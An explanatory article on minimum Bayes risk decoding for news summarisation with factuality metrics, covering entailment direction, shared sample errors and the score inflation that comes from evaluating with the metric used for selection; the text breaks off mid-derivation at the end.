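# Minimum Bayes risk decoding with a factuality metric, and the problem of evaluating with the metric that was optimised

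## What are minimum Bayes risk decoding and factuality metrics?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a method for choosing among a language model's possible outputs. It draws a batch of outputs from the model, compares them with each other using a scoring function, and keeps the one that agrees best, on average, with the rest. Researchers first used the method in parsing and speech recognition, then in machine translation, and more recently in summarisation. In summarisation, the scoring function can be a factuality metric, which estimates how far a source document supports the statements in its summary. Factuality in this sense is also called faithfulness or factual consistency. Combining MBR decoding with a factuality metric is attractive because summarisation models still make things up, but selecting outputs by a metric can inflate their scores on that metric, which makes the scores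 hard to interpret.

### From probabilities to a single text

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the input x and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole output y:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Given a news article, the model assigns a probability to every possible summary, including bad ones and the empty one. Decoding selects a single summary from that distribution.

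Decoding traditionally aims for the most probable output, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Searching every possible text is infeasible, so programs approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token at each step. Beam search keeps a few partial texts, often four or five, extends each of them, and prunes back to the best few. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so ten runs can give ten different summaries. Sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities is called ancestral sampling. Common variants cut off the least likely tokens (nucleus and epsilon sampling) or sharpen the distribution (a low temperature).

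*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) argued against the intuitive policy of choosing the most probable text in machine translation. Earlier work had found that the most probable translation under a neural model is often the empty string. Eikema and Aziz's explanation was that the top-ranked text holds almost none of the probability. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence in their test sets. Between English and German, the distinct translations in those samples covered on average only 7% to 9% of the total probability, and for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, less than 1%. For 87% of the Sinhala sentences translated into English, all 1,000 samples were different. When the distribution is this flat, the most probable translation leads the others by only a tiny amount of probability.

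The samples still matched human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, usually better than the beam search outputs did. So the model's information about a good translation seems to lie in what its many plausible outputs have in common, and MBR decoding is a way to extract it.

### The rule and its sample estimate

The method needs a utility, a function u(y, r) that scores an output y against a reference text r. With a human-written reference to hand, one could simply take the output that scores highest against it. At generation time there is no such reference, so MBR decoding lets the model's own distribution stand in for it and picks the output with the highest expected utility:

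$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,u(y, r)\,]$$

The "risk" in the name is expected loss, which is expected utility with the sign reversed, so minimising risk is the same as maximising expected utility.

Nobody can compute this exactly. As Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, point out, both the average and the search for the best y run over all possible strings. In practice a program draws N candidates, the outputs it may select, and M pseudo-references r₁, …, r_M, sampled outputs that play the part of the missing human text. It then chooses

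$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} u(y, r_j)$$

This approach assumes that the model's distribution is a decent substitute for the distribution of good answers, an assumption that Daheim and colleagues single out. If the model is consistently wrong in some way, its pseudo-references are wrong in the same way.

The choice of utility strongly affects which text MBR decoding selects. If u is 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of a text is its probability, and MBR decoding becomes MAP decoding. This utility gives no credit for a near miss, so it suits translations and summaries poorly, since they can be worded well in many ways. It makes more sense when answers are short. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that self-consistency, a popular technique in which a model works through a problem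 several times and the most frequent final answer is chosen, is MBR decoding with exact match on the final answer as the utility.

The same samples can serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, and in much of the literature they do. Bertsch and colleagues recommend separate sets. Candidates should be good because one of them becomes the output, while pseudo-references should be representative because they are used to estimate an average over the whole distribution. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) follow this advice in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, where they settled on 16 candidates and 64 pseudo-references for each article.

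### A small example

Take a news report that a light aircraft making an emergency landing killed two people on a beach near Lisbon. Suppose a model produces three one-sentence summaries of it:

- A: "Two people died in Portugal."
- B: "Two people died in Spain."
- C: "Three people died in Spain."

In this example, the three sentences serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, and the utility is the share of words that two sentences have in common. Each sentence has five words. A and B differ only in the country, so they score 4/5 = 0.8. A and C share "people", "died" and "in", so they score 3/5 = 0.6.

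| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | **0.87** |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

B wins, because it sits in the middle: it agrees with A on the number and with C on the country. It is also false, and A, the only correct sentence, loses. Nothing in the calculation refers to the news report. The report had its influence earlier, when the model generated the samples, and after that the procedure measures only agreement. (Leaving out the comparisons of each sentence with itself would lower all three averages but not change the winner.)

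With three samples this takes nine comparisons. In general it takes N times M, which is 1,024 per article in Soetedjo and colleagues' setting. The comparisons are fast when the utility counts shared words and slow when each one requires running a neural network. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the number of comparisons by using fewer pseudo-references than candidates. Using 405 samples in both roles took 405² = 164,025 comparisons per sentence. Using 1,005 candidates and only 100 pseudo-references took 100,500, and the translations scored better in all three language pairs under BEER, the translation metric that also served as the utility. Eikema and Aziz also saved computation by ranking the candidates with a fast utility first and applying the slower one only to a short list.

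### Where the method comes from

Bertsch and colleagues trace the principle to Bayesian decision theory, which has roots in the eighteenth century and holds that someone acting under uncertainty should take the option with the greatest expected utility. Language researchers took it up in the 1990s for parsing and speech recognition, and Shankar Kumar and William Byrne brought it to statistical machine translation in the early 2000s. Early systems often worked on lattices, graphs that compactly represent an enormous number of possible translations. Exact calculation over a lattice was possible only with utilities that break down word by word.

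Neural translation systems arrived in the 2010s and mostly used beam search. MBR decoding was rarely used, and usually with beam search outputs. Eikema and Aziz revived it in 2020 by using ancestral samples instead, which reflect the model's distribution without bias. Their first results were promising but mixed. With 30 samples per sentence, MBR decoding beat beam search on the test sets for language pairs with little training data (26.0 against 24.3 points on METEOR, a metric that compares a translation with a human one) but lost to it between English and German (34.4 against 37.1). METEOR was also the utility that MBR decoding optimised, so if anything the comparison favoured MBR decoding.

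Researchers applied MBR decoding to summarisation later and have studied it far less there. Bertsch and colleagues tried it on news articles with BART, a summarisation model from 2019, drawing 30 candidates and 30 pseudo-references. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. Beam search scored 43.2, and MBR decoding with ROUGE-1 as its utility scored 46.9. When the utility was BERTScore, which compares neural representations of words, the ROUGE-1 score was still 46.0. But word overlap with a human summary is a poor guide to whether a summary is true to its article, which is what factuality metrics are meant to measure.

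### How a factuality metric works

A factuality metric scores how well a document supports its summary. A summary can be true without being fully supported. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a summary that adds correct background information missing from the article. A factuality metric should give that summary a lower score because it is inconsistent with its source.

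One family of metrics relies on entailment, where the truth of one text makes another true. Natural language inference (NLI) models take a premise and a hypothesis and estimate the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They work badly when the premise is a whole article and the hypothesis is a whole summary, because their training data consist mostly of single sentences. In Laban and colleagues' example, a summary whose third sentence has no basis in the document still gets an entailment probability of 0.91.

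They therefore split both texts into sentences and run the NLI model on every pair. For each summary sentence, the simplest version of SummaC keeps the highest entailment score from any document sentence, on the reasoning that one supporting sentence is enough. In the example, the three summary sentences get 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The metric averages these to get 0.67. The unsupported sentence now lowers the score, which would be 0.985 without it.

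Another type of factuality metric uses question answering. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) masks a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and treats it as the expected answer. One model turns the rest of the sentence into a question. A second model answers that question from the source document alone, and the metric measures the word overlap between the two answers. It repeats this for the other phrases and averages the results. In one example from the paper, the summary said that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. Asked who could return with Reid, the answering model found Ross Wallace in the article, and the mismatch revealed the error. Other metrics of this kind, such as QuestEval, also generate questions from the document to test whether the summary leaves things out.

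More recent designs split a summary into claims, small statements that need no further division, and check each one. A sentence can mix a true statement with a false one, and a score for the whole sentence may hide the false one. *FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) uses a language model to extract the claims. An NLI model then compares each claim with every sentence of the document. The score for each comparison is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and the claim keeps the highest score. Pronouns and descriptions can lower this score. For example, a claim about the rugby player Billy Vunipola got only 0.6 against a sentence that called him "the 24-years-old player". FENICE therefore tries the sentence again with the other names that the document uses for the same person. If the claim still scores below 0.8, the metric compares it with passages of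 five sentences and with the whole document. The final score is the average over all claims.

*FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, with two differences. It filters the extracted claims, because the language model sometimes produces useless ones, such as "The mass is a noun" from a sentence about a mass rising above the sea. It also takes the minimum score over the claims, where FENICE takes the average, so that several safe statements can't make up for an invented one. On the three sentence scores from the SummaC example, averaging gives 0.67 and the minimum gives 0.04.

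Another, blunter approach is to give a large language model the document, the summary and grading instructions. Scirè and colleagues object to its cost and to the risk that a closed model was trained on the test examples.

None of these metrics is close to replacing a careful reader. Yang and colleagues, who designed FIZZ, compared it with other metrics on AggreFact, a benchmark that pools nine datasets of human judgements. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a metric's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so random guessing scores 50%. FIZZ scored highest, at 71.0%, while the question-answering metric QAFactEval scored 65.9% and a trained version of SummaC scored 63.0%.

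### What the metric compares the summary with

All the metrics just described check a summary against its source. Researchers call them reference-free because they need no human-written summary; in translation, the usual term is quality estimation (QE). Reference-based metrics, such as ROUGE and BERTScore, compare the output with a reference text. An entailment model can work either way, depending on which text is the premise. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, built metrics of both types and found that the reference-free ones did worse. They attributed this to length, since their NLI models had been trained on short sentences and a source document has many more sentences than a reference summary. The distinction matters for MBR decoding because the utility u(y, r) takes a reference as an argument, and a pseudo-reference can serve as that reference.

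### The two standard datasets

Most summarisation experiments on this subject use two collections of news articles, and results on one often fail to carry over to the other. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two outlets with their bullet-point highlights. The standard version, which *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) helped to establish, has 287,226 training pairs and 11,490 test pairs. The articles average 781 tokens and the summaries 56, or just under four sentences. The summaries are largely extractive, meaning they reuse the article's wording. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 39.5 scored by See and colleagues' neural model.

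The summaries in XSum, by contrast, are highly abstractive, meaning that they put the content in new words. To build the dataset, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, took the introductory sentence out of each of 226,711 BBC articles and used it as the summary. (The beach accident near Lisbon is one of these examples.) The summaries average 23 words. About 36% of their words and 83% of their two-word sequences do not occur in the article, compared with about 17% and 54% in both the CNN and Daily Mail datasets. Copying the opening of the article scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1 on XSum.

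The rewording makes summaries less factual. Durmus and colleagues had people judge summary sentences from several models, leaving out those that only copied a passage. For BertSum, the best of these models, the judges' ratings were favourable 95% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 61% of the time on XSum. For an older model, the figures were 70% and 40%. A selection method therefore has far more errors to remove on XSum, but automatic checking is also harder there. FEQA's correlation with the human ratings was 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. Word-overlap metrics were weakly informative on CNN/DailyMail and had no significant correlation with the ratings on XSum. Soetedjo and colleagues also cite recent work that found the human-written summaries in both datasets to be of low quality, which affects every score that uses them as references.

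## How can a factuality metric serve as the utility?

The utility in MBR decoding takes two arguments, a candidate y and a pseudo-reference r, but most factuality metrics take a summary and its source document x. Researchers can deal with the mismatch in three ways. They can run an entailment model on pairs of samples, to estimate whether one sampled summary implies another. They can score each candidate against the document and ignore the pseudo-references. Or they can do both and add up the results:

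$$S(y) = w \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u(y, r_j) \; + \; (1-w)\cdot f(y, x)$$

Here u is the entailment score for a pair of samples, f is a source-based metric such as FENICE or FIZZ, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Soetedjo and colleagues' system, ConSUM, uses such a weighted sum. Setting w to 1 leaves only the agreement between samples, and setting it to 0 leaves only the check against the source.

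### A source-based utility turns MBR decoding into reranking

Suppose the utility is simply f(y, x), so that a candidate gets the same score whatever the pseudo-reference. Its expected utility is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(y, x) = f(y, x)$$

because the average of M identical numbers is that number. The pseudo-references no longer affect the choice. What remains is a rule to score each candidate against the document and keep the best, which is reranking. This is a sensible procedure and a cheap one, since it takes one evaluation per candidate and not one for every pair of texts. But it makes no use of agreement among the samples, so the usual arguments for MBR decoding don't apply to it. In the weighted sum, f passes through the averaging in the same way. Drawing more pseudo-references gives a steadier estimate of the agreement term and changes nothing in the source term.

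Now suppose the experimenter also grades the chosen summary with f. By construction,

$$f(\hat{y}, x) = \max_{i} f(y_i, x)$$

For any document, the chosen candidate scores at least as high on f as every other candidate. If f counted commas, the method would choose the summary with the most commas, and the evaluation would show an improvement. Comparing the chosen candidate with a random one on f is therefore circular, because the direction of the result is predictable in advance. A summary from outside the pool, such as one from beam search, could still score higher. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) encountered this circularity in machine translation in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They selected translations with one metric at a time and graded the results with many. Translations selected with a quality estimation metric always scored best on that metric, which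 they point out is true "by definition".

The reference-based metrics in their experiment showed the same pattern, but there it was an empirical finding. Selection picks the candidate y with the highest average u(y, r) over the model's own samples r, while evaluation computes u(y, h) for a human-written reference h. A candidate can do well on one and badly on the other, so the evaluation is less circular. The pattern still appears in summarisation. When Bertsch and colleagues used BERTScore as the utility on CNN/DailyMail, the summaries scored 88.7 on BERTScore, against 88.4 with ROUGE-1 as the utility. The summaries chosen with ROUGE-1 scored higher on ROUGE-1.

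A candidate that scores well against pseudo-references can also score well against human references because the samples resemble what a person would write. But the metric may also be biased towards certain candidates, such as longer ones, regardless of the reference. Any part of u that depends only on the candidate is unchanged by the averaging, just as f was, and it counts again in the evaluation.

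### Entailment has a direction

The reason to compare samples by entailment rather than general similarity is that similar sentences can report very different facts. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger give the example of the candidate "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia" and the reference "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine". They tested whether metrics scored a correct paraphrase of the reference above a near-copy with an error in it. On errors of meaning in translation, their two entailment metrics did so about 92% of the time, compared with 61% for BERTScore and 29% for ROUGE. Guessing would give 50%.

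Entailment is not symmetric, however. "The firm cut 40 jobs in Leeds" entails "the firm cut jobs", but the reverse does not hold. The designer of the utility therefore has to choose which text is the premise. If the pseudo-reference is the premise, safe and vague candidates score well, because a statement with little content follows from many others. Making the candidate the premise instead favours candidates that cover more, because a text that asserts more also entails more.

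The two directions of entailment in MBR decoding play roles similar to precision and recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about training models to write accurate long answers, defines precision as the share of an answer's claims that are true and recall as the share of the relevant true facts that the answer contains. Its ideal objective includes both, since a model could get perfect precision by making one trivial claim. In MBR decoding, the model's own samples take the place of the true facts.

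A small example shows how much this matters. The source says that a firm cut 40 jobs in Leeds, and the model produces four samples:

- A: "cut 40 jobs in Leeds"
- B: "cut 400 jobs in Leeds"
- C: "cut 400 jobs"
- D: "cut jobs"

We treat 40 and 400 as incompatible, although strictly a firm that has cut 400 jobs has also cut 40. We also leave out the comparison of each sample with itself, so each candidate has three pseudo-references.

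| Candidate | Share of the others that entail it | Share of the others that it entails | Share entailed minus share contradicted | Supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | **yes** |
| B | 0 | **2/3** | **1/3** | no |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | no |
| D | **1** | 0 | 0 | **yes** |

When the pseudo-reference must entail the candidate, the method picks D, the vague summary. D gets a perfect score because all the other samples imply that the firm cut jobs. C scores one third because only B entails it. A and B score zero because no other sample contains both the place and the same number.

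When the candidate must entail the pseudo-reference, B wins because it implies both C and D, while A implies only D. The method picks the most detailed version of the majority's account, which is wrong. A still loses when we average the two directions. D scores 1/2, B and C each score 1/3, and A scores 1/6.

The source check rules out B and C but leaves A and D tied, because it tests whether the document supports a summary, not how much the summary conveys. Such metrics generally fail to penalise vagueness. So none of these scores singles out A, the only summary that is both correct and complete.

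The example also shows that evaluating with the metric that was optimised is only partly circular when the metric is reference-based. Suppose a human-written reference has the same content as A. Under the direction that selected D, D again scores 1, so the evaluation does not detect its vagueness. Under the direction that selected B, B scores 0 against the human reference, which reveals the error.

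The fourth column matters because it is close to what researchers use in practice. Chen and Eger tried five formulas, each in both directions and as an average of the two. For summaries graded against references, the best combination used the candidate as the premise and subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. Soetedjo and colleagues used this version as their utility. The subtraction makes sense with a human reference, because contradicting a trustworthy text is strong evidence of an error. But contradicting a pseudo-reference shows only that at least one of the two texts is wrong. In the Leeds example, A is right but ranks last because it contradicts both B and C.

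This direction also doesn't penalise an invented detail unless it contradicts one of the pseudo-references. Adding a claim to a summary never reduces what it entails, so "cut 40 jobs in Leeds and sacked its chairman" entails everything that A does. A check against the source has to catch the invented detail. That check should clearly test whether the document entails the summary, since a summary need not entail the whole document.

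### Combining agreement with the source

The weighted sum can do better than either of its parts. One part is the share of other samples that each candidate entails, and the other is the source check, scored 1 or 0. Both sets of scores are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With equal weights, A gets 0.50, B 0.21, D −0.21 and C −0.50. The source check keeps the false summaries from winning, and coverage breaks the tie between A and D.

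The weighted sum favours A over B only while the weight on agreement is below about 0.59. At 0.75, the weight in ConSUM, B leads by 0.81 to 0.25. If the utility also subtracts contradictions, A cannot win at any weight above zero, because D ties with it on the source check and beats it on agreement. The sum then picks D at low weights and B at high ones. The weighted sum also doesn't help if the pseudo-reference must entail the candidate, since D then comes first, alone or tied, on both the source check and agreement.

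The system uses the same weight on agreement for every document. A high weight works better when the samples are reliable and the source metric is noisy, and a low weight works better when the samples share a mistake. Tuning can find the weight that works best on average, but it can't identify which case applies to a given document.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

Soetedjo and colleagues argue that pseudo-references help by penalising information that diverges from the model's consensus. This works when the error is the outlier, but in the Leeds example it would penalise the true claim. Agreement among samples is evidence of truth only to the extent that the model's errors differ from sample to sample.

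Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, express much the same idea in an equation. Let q be the quality that a human judge would assign to a candidate, u₁, …, u_M its scores against the pseudo-references, and ū their average. Then

$$(q - \bar{u})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(q - u_j)^2}_{\text{bias}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(\bar{u} - u_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

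(Their version also averages over the candidates.) The left side is the error in the estimated quality. The bias term measures how wrong the individual scores are, and the diversity term measures how much they differ from one another.

Suppose candidate B's true quality is 0 and the metric checks whether B entails each of the other samples. B scores 0 against A and 1 against both C and D, so the average is 2/3 and the squared error is 4/9. The equation gives the same result, 2/3 − 2/9. The error is this low because A disagrees with B. If A had also contained 400, all three scores would be 1, diversity would be zero, and the error would rise to 1.

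More samples don't necessarily fix this. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that if the samples are independent of each other given the right answer, a larger sample can only add information about that answer, and that without this condition improvement is not guaranteed. A shared misconception breaks the condition, because even someone who knew the right answer could predict the error in one sample from the error in another.

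Agreement is still useful, and many methods rely on it. Self-consistency requires an exact match, but other methods that Bertsch and colleagues count as MBR decoding use softer comparisons suited to open-ended text. Some compare shared word sequences, while the "crowd sampling" that Mirac Suzgun and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses a neural similarity score. These methods reward typical wording or meaning in general, without singling out factual claims.

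Work on long-form factuality more often uses agreement to estimate confidence in an answer than to choose between answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) includes a method that splits a response into claims and measures whether other sampled responses entail each one. This is the direction that favoured D, but its preference for vagueness is harmless here because "The firm cut jobs" does deserve more confidence than "the firm cut 40 jobs in Leeds". The preference becomes a problem when a program searches for the summary with the highest confidence.

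*Embedding Trust* (2025) compares whole responses instead of splitting them into claims. Its score depends on how widely the embeddings of several responses are scattered, and it treats wide scatter as a sign of nonfactual content. Six to eight samples performed nearly as well as ten, so the score takes fairly little compute. Performance was less stable across datasets. When the stronger GPT-4.1 Mini generated the responses, detection improved on one test set and got worse on another.

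A system can also refuse to answer when its samples disagree. One baseline in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) generates an answer, samples more, and returns the original only if at least half of the others support it. A language model judges whether two answers match, and its instructions include "Ignore factual correctness entirely." The baseline therefore measures agreement rather than factual correctness, as does every method that compares samples only with each other.

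How much the limitation matters depends on how often the samples share an error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied shared errors in question answering. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested semantic entropy, a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so chance is 0.5. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is near or below chance.

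Better models may not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models and found that varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's frontier systems. If it does, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

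*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) draws on 265,000 sampled answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, agreement reached about 0.8 on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding presents these results as a sign of overconfidence in frontier models.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to investigate why samples agree on a wrong answer. They looked at runs of 50 samples in which the most frequent answer was wrong. They estimated how likely the model was to give each wrong answer from other runs on the same question, then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a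 mathematics competition. In a separate experiment with five open-weight models, it reproduced almost all of the agreement.

Samples can be drawn independently and still agree on a falsehood, because the model has a stable preference for it. Drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely. Zhang and colleagues still find agreement somewhat useful as a signal of correctness, with AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85, and describe it as "graded evidence, not certification".

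These figures come from questions with short answers and no source document, so the rates may differ in summarisation, where the model has the article to work from. A summary also contains several claims, and agreement between samples may be informative about only some of them. *DECK* (2026) therefore suggests measuring agreement claim by claim, though its own experiments cover only short answers. A model writing a biography might repeat a common misconception in every sample but invent a different obscure date each time, and comparing samples would reveal only the invented dates.

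Taking the pseudo-references from another model can make their errors differ more from the candidates' errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested the idea on reasoning problems, using agreement across models to select among 12 candidates from one model. This beat the generator's self-consistency in all seven comparisons, by between 0.5 and 20 percentage points, though errors that the models shared still limited accuracy.

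In 2018, Hayato Kobayashi proposed a summarisation method that takes outputs from several models and keeps the one most similar to the rest. Bertsch and colleagues classify this as MBR decoding over a mixture of models. Its utility was the similarity of sentence embeddings, which has the weakness Chen and Eger describe, that two sentences can be close in meaning overall but differ on a fact, such as whether a firm cut 40 jobs or 400.

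## Why does choosing the best-scoring output inflate its score?

A summary can score highly on a factuality metric because its source supports it or because the metric overrates it, and the top scorer in a batch usually scores highly for both reasons. Its score therefore tends to overstate its quality, even if the metric is right on average across all summaries. With a few simplifying assumptions, we can calculate by how much.

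### A model of the inflation

Write the selection metric's score for a candidate as its true quality plus an error:

$$m = q + e$$

Suppose a document has N independent candidates, whose quality q and error e each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a candidate's error is independent of its quality. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score m. All gains below are relative to a candidate picked at random.

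Let a_N be the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The scores have standard deviation sd(m), so

$$\text{gain on the metric} = a_N \cdot \mathrm{sd}(m)$$

Quality accounts for only part of this. Under these assumptions, a candidate that scores one point above average is on average var(q)/var(m) points better than average. Multiplying the metric gain by this fraction gives

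$$\text{gain in quality} = a_N \cdot \frac{\mathrm{var}(q)}{\mathrm{sd}(m)}$$

A fraction var(q)/var(m) of the gain is real, and this fraction doesn't depend on the number of candidates. The rest is inflation, which machine translation researchers call metric bias.

Now grade the winner with a different metric, whose errors have the same variance as e and a correlation of c with it. The same reasoning gives

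$$\text{gain on the evaluation metric} = a_N \cdot \frac{\mathrm{var}(q) + c\,\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{sd}(m)}$$

Setting c to 1 gives the gain on the selection metric, and setting it to 0 gives the gain in quality. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1.5, then sd(m) is √3.25, or about 1.80.

| Candidates | Gain on selection metric | Gain on evaluation metric (c = 0.5) | Gain in quality |
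|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.30 |

With 16 candidates, selection improves quality by almost a full standard deviation, but the score on the selection metric rises by more than three times as much, and the score on the evaluation metric by about twice as much. Drawing more candidates improves quality further, but each extra point of quality comes with 2.25 points of inflation in the selection metric.

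If c were 0, the evaluation metric would show a gain of 0.98, which is the true gain, even though it is no more accurate than the selection metric. Its errors would be unrelated to the reason the candidate won, so they would cancel out over many documents. When measuring the gain, it therefore matters more that the errors are independent than that they are small. However, real metrics tend to share errors, so c is unlikely to be 0.

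A perfect metric would have raised quality by 1.77 points. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that when quality is normally distributed, no selection rule can raise it by more than a_N times the standard deviation of quality. The imperfect metric achieves about 55% of that maximum, a fraction equal to its correlation with quality. The share of its score gain that reflects a real improvement in quality is the square of that correlation, or 31%.

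FEQA's correlation with human ratings on CNN/DailyMail was 0.32. Squaring that gives about 10%, which would be the real share for a metric with that correlation. This is only an illustration, because the human ratings are themselves noisy and the FEQA figure pools summaries of many articles, whereas selection compares candidates for one article. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that selection depends on how well a metric separates the outputs for a single prompt, and that agreement with people over a whole dataset can be a poor guide to this. A metric might correlate well with human ratings because some articles are easier to summarise than others, yet be useless for choosing between two summaries of the same article.

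*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same formulas for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small set of test questions. Their model includes an error that all the candidates share, which doesn't affect which one wins. They tested the formulas on rewrites by Qwen models, selecting on some questions and measuring the winner's real advantage on others. Across nine settings, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that was real differed from the normal model's prediction by 0.064 on average, although the prediction's inputs came from the same data. With 16 selection questions, that share ranged from 1% to 51%.

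### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error.

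The optimizer's curse weakens as the true values of the options move further apart. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and at 0.21 when they are 2 apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.) In summarisation, the equivalent gap is the difference in factuality between candidate summaries of the same document. A confident model may produce 16 near-paraphrases that are about equally factual, so the metric's errors determine which one scores highest.

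Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before relying on them. In the normal model, this means multiplying each candidate's advantage over the average by var(q)/var(m), which cuts the reported gain from 3.2 to 0.98. The adjustment corrects the reported gain but doesn't change which candidate is chosen, because multiplying all the advantages by the same number keeps their order. It also requires an estimate of var(q), so people would have to judge several candidates for each document.

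### Errors that averaging removes, and errors that it doesn't

So far, e has been a single quantity. With a utility that compares a candidate y with a pseudo-reference r, it helps to split the error in two:

$$u(y, r) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon(y, r)$$

Here b is a bias in the candidate's score that is the same for every reference, such as the higher scores that some metrics assign to longer texts. The noise ε depends on the particular pair, for instance when a pseudo-reference happens to phrase a fact the same way as the candidate. Averaging over M pseudo-references divides the variance of the noise by M but does not change b.

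Scoring the winner against a new human-written reference has a similar effect. The program didn't use that reference to select the winner, so the new score still includes the bias but not the noise that helped the winner. The next table shows the expected gains with 16 candidates when quality and bias each have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.

| Pseudo-references | Gain in selection score | Gain against a human reference | Gain in quality |
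|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.06 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 2.35 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 2.54 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

More pseudo-references lead to better choices and bring the scores in the first two columns closer together. Both columns show twice the actual gain in quality, because the bias contributes as much as quality does, so an experimenter could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation that the gain is real. Grading against a human reference with the same metric can reveal overfitting to the pseudo-references, but not a fault in the metric.

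In Hu and Tang's experiments, the noise shrank as the number of questions grew. When their systems selected repeatedly on the same 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Adding questions would not shrink a bias in this way. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst chooses a treatment using a model with the wrong functional form. The analyst correctly keeps separate data for evaluation, but none of the chosen treatment's promised benefit is real.

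The split assumes that the noise averages to zero over the model's samples. This assumption fails when the samples share a mistake, like the figure of 400 jobs in the Leeds example. A human reference exposes this kind of error.

For metrics that check the summary against its source, such as FENICE and FIZZ, all of the error is bias. A human-written summary can't reveal this bias, because these metrics don't use one.

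The decomposition by Kamigaito and colleagues, in which the squared error of the average score equals a bias term minus a diversity term, leads to the same conclusion. Substituting the split into their equation gives

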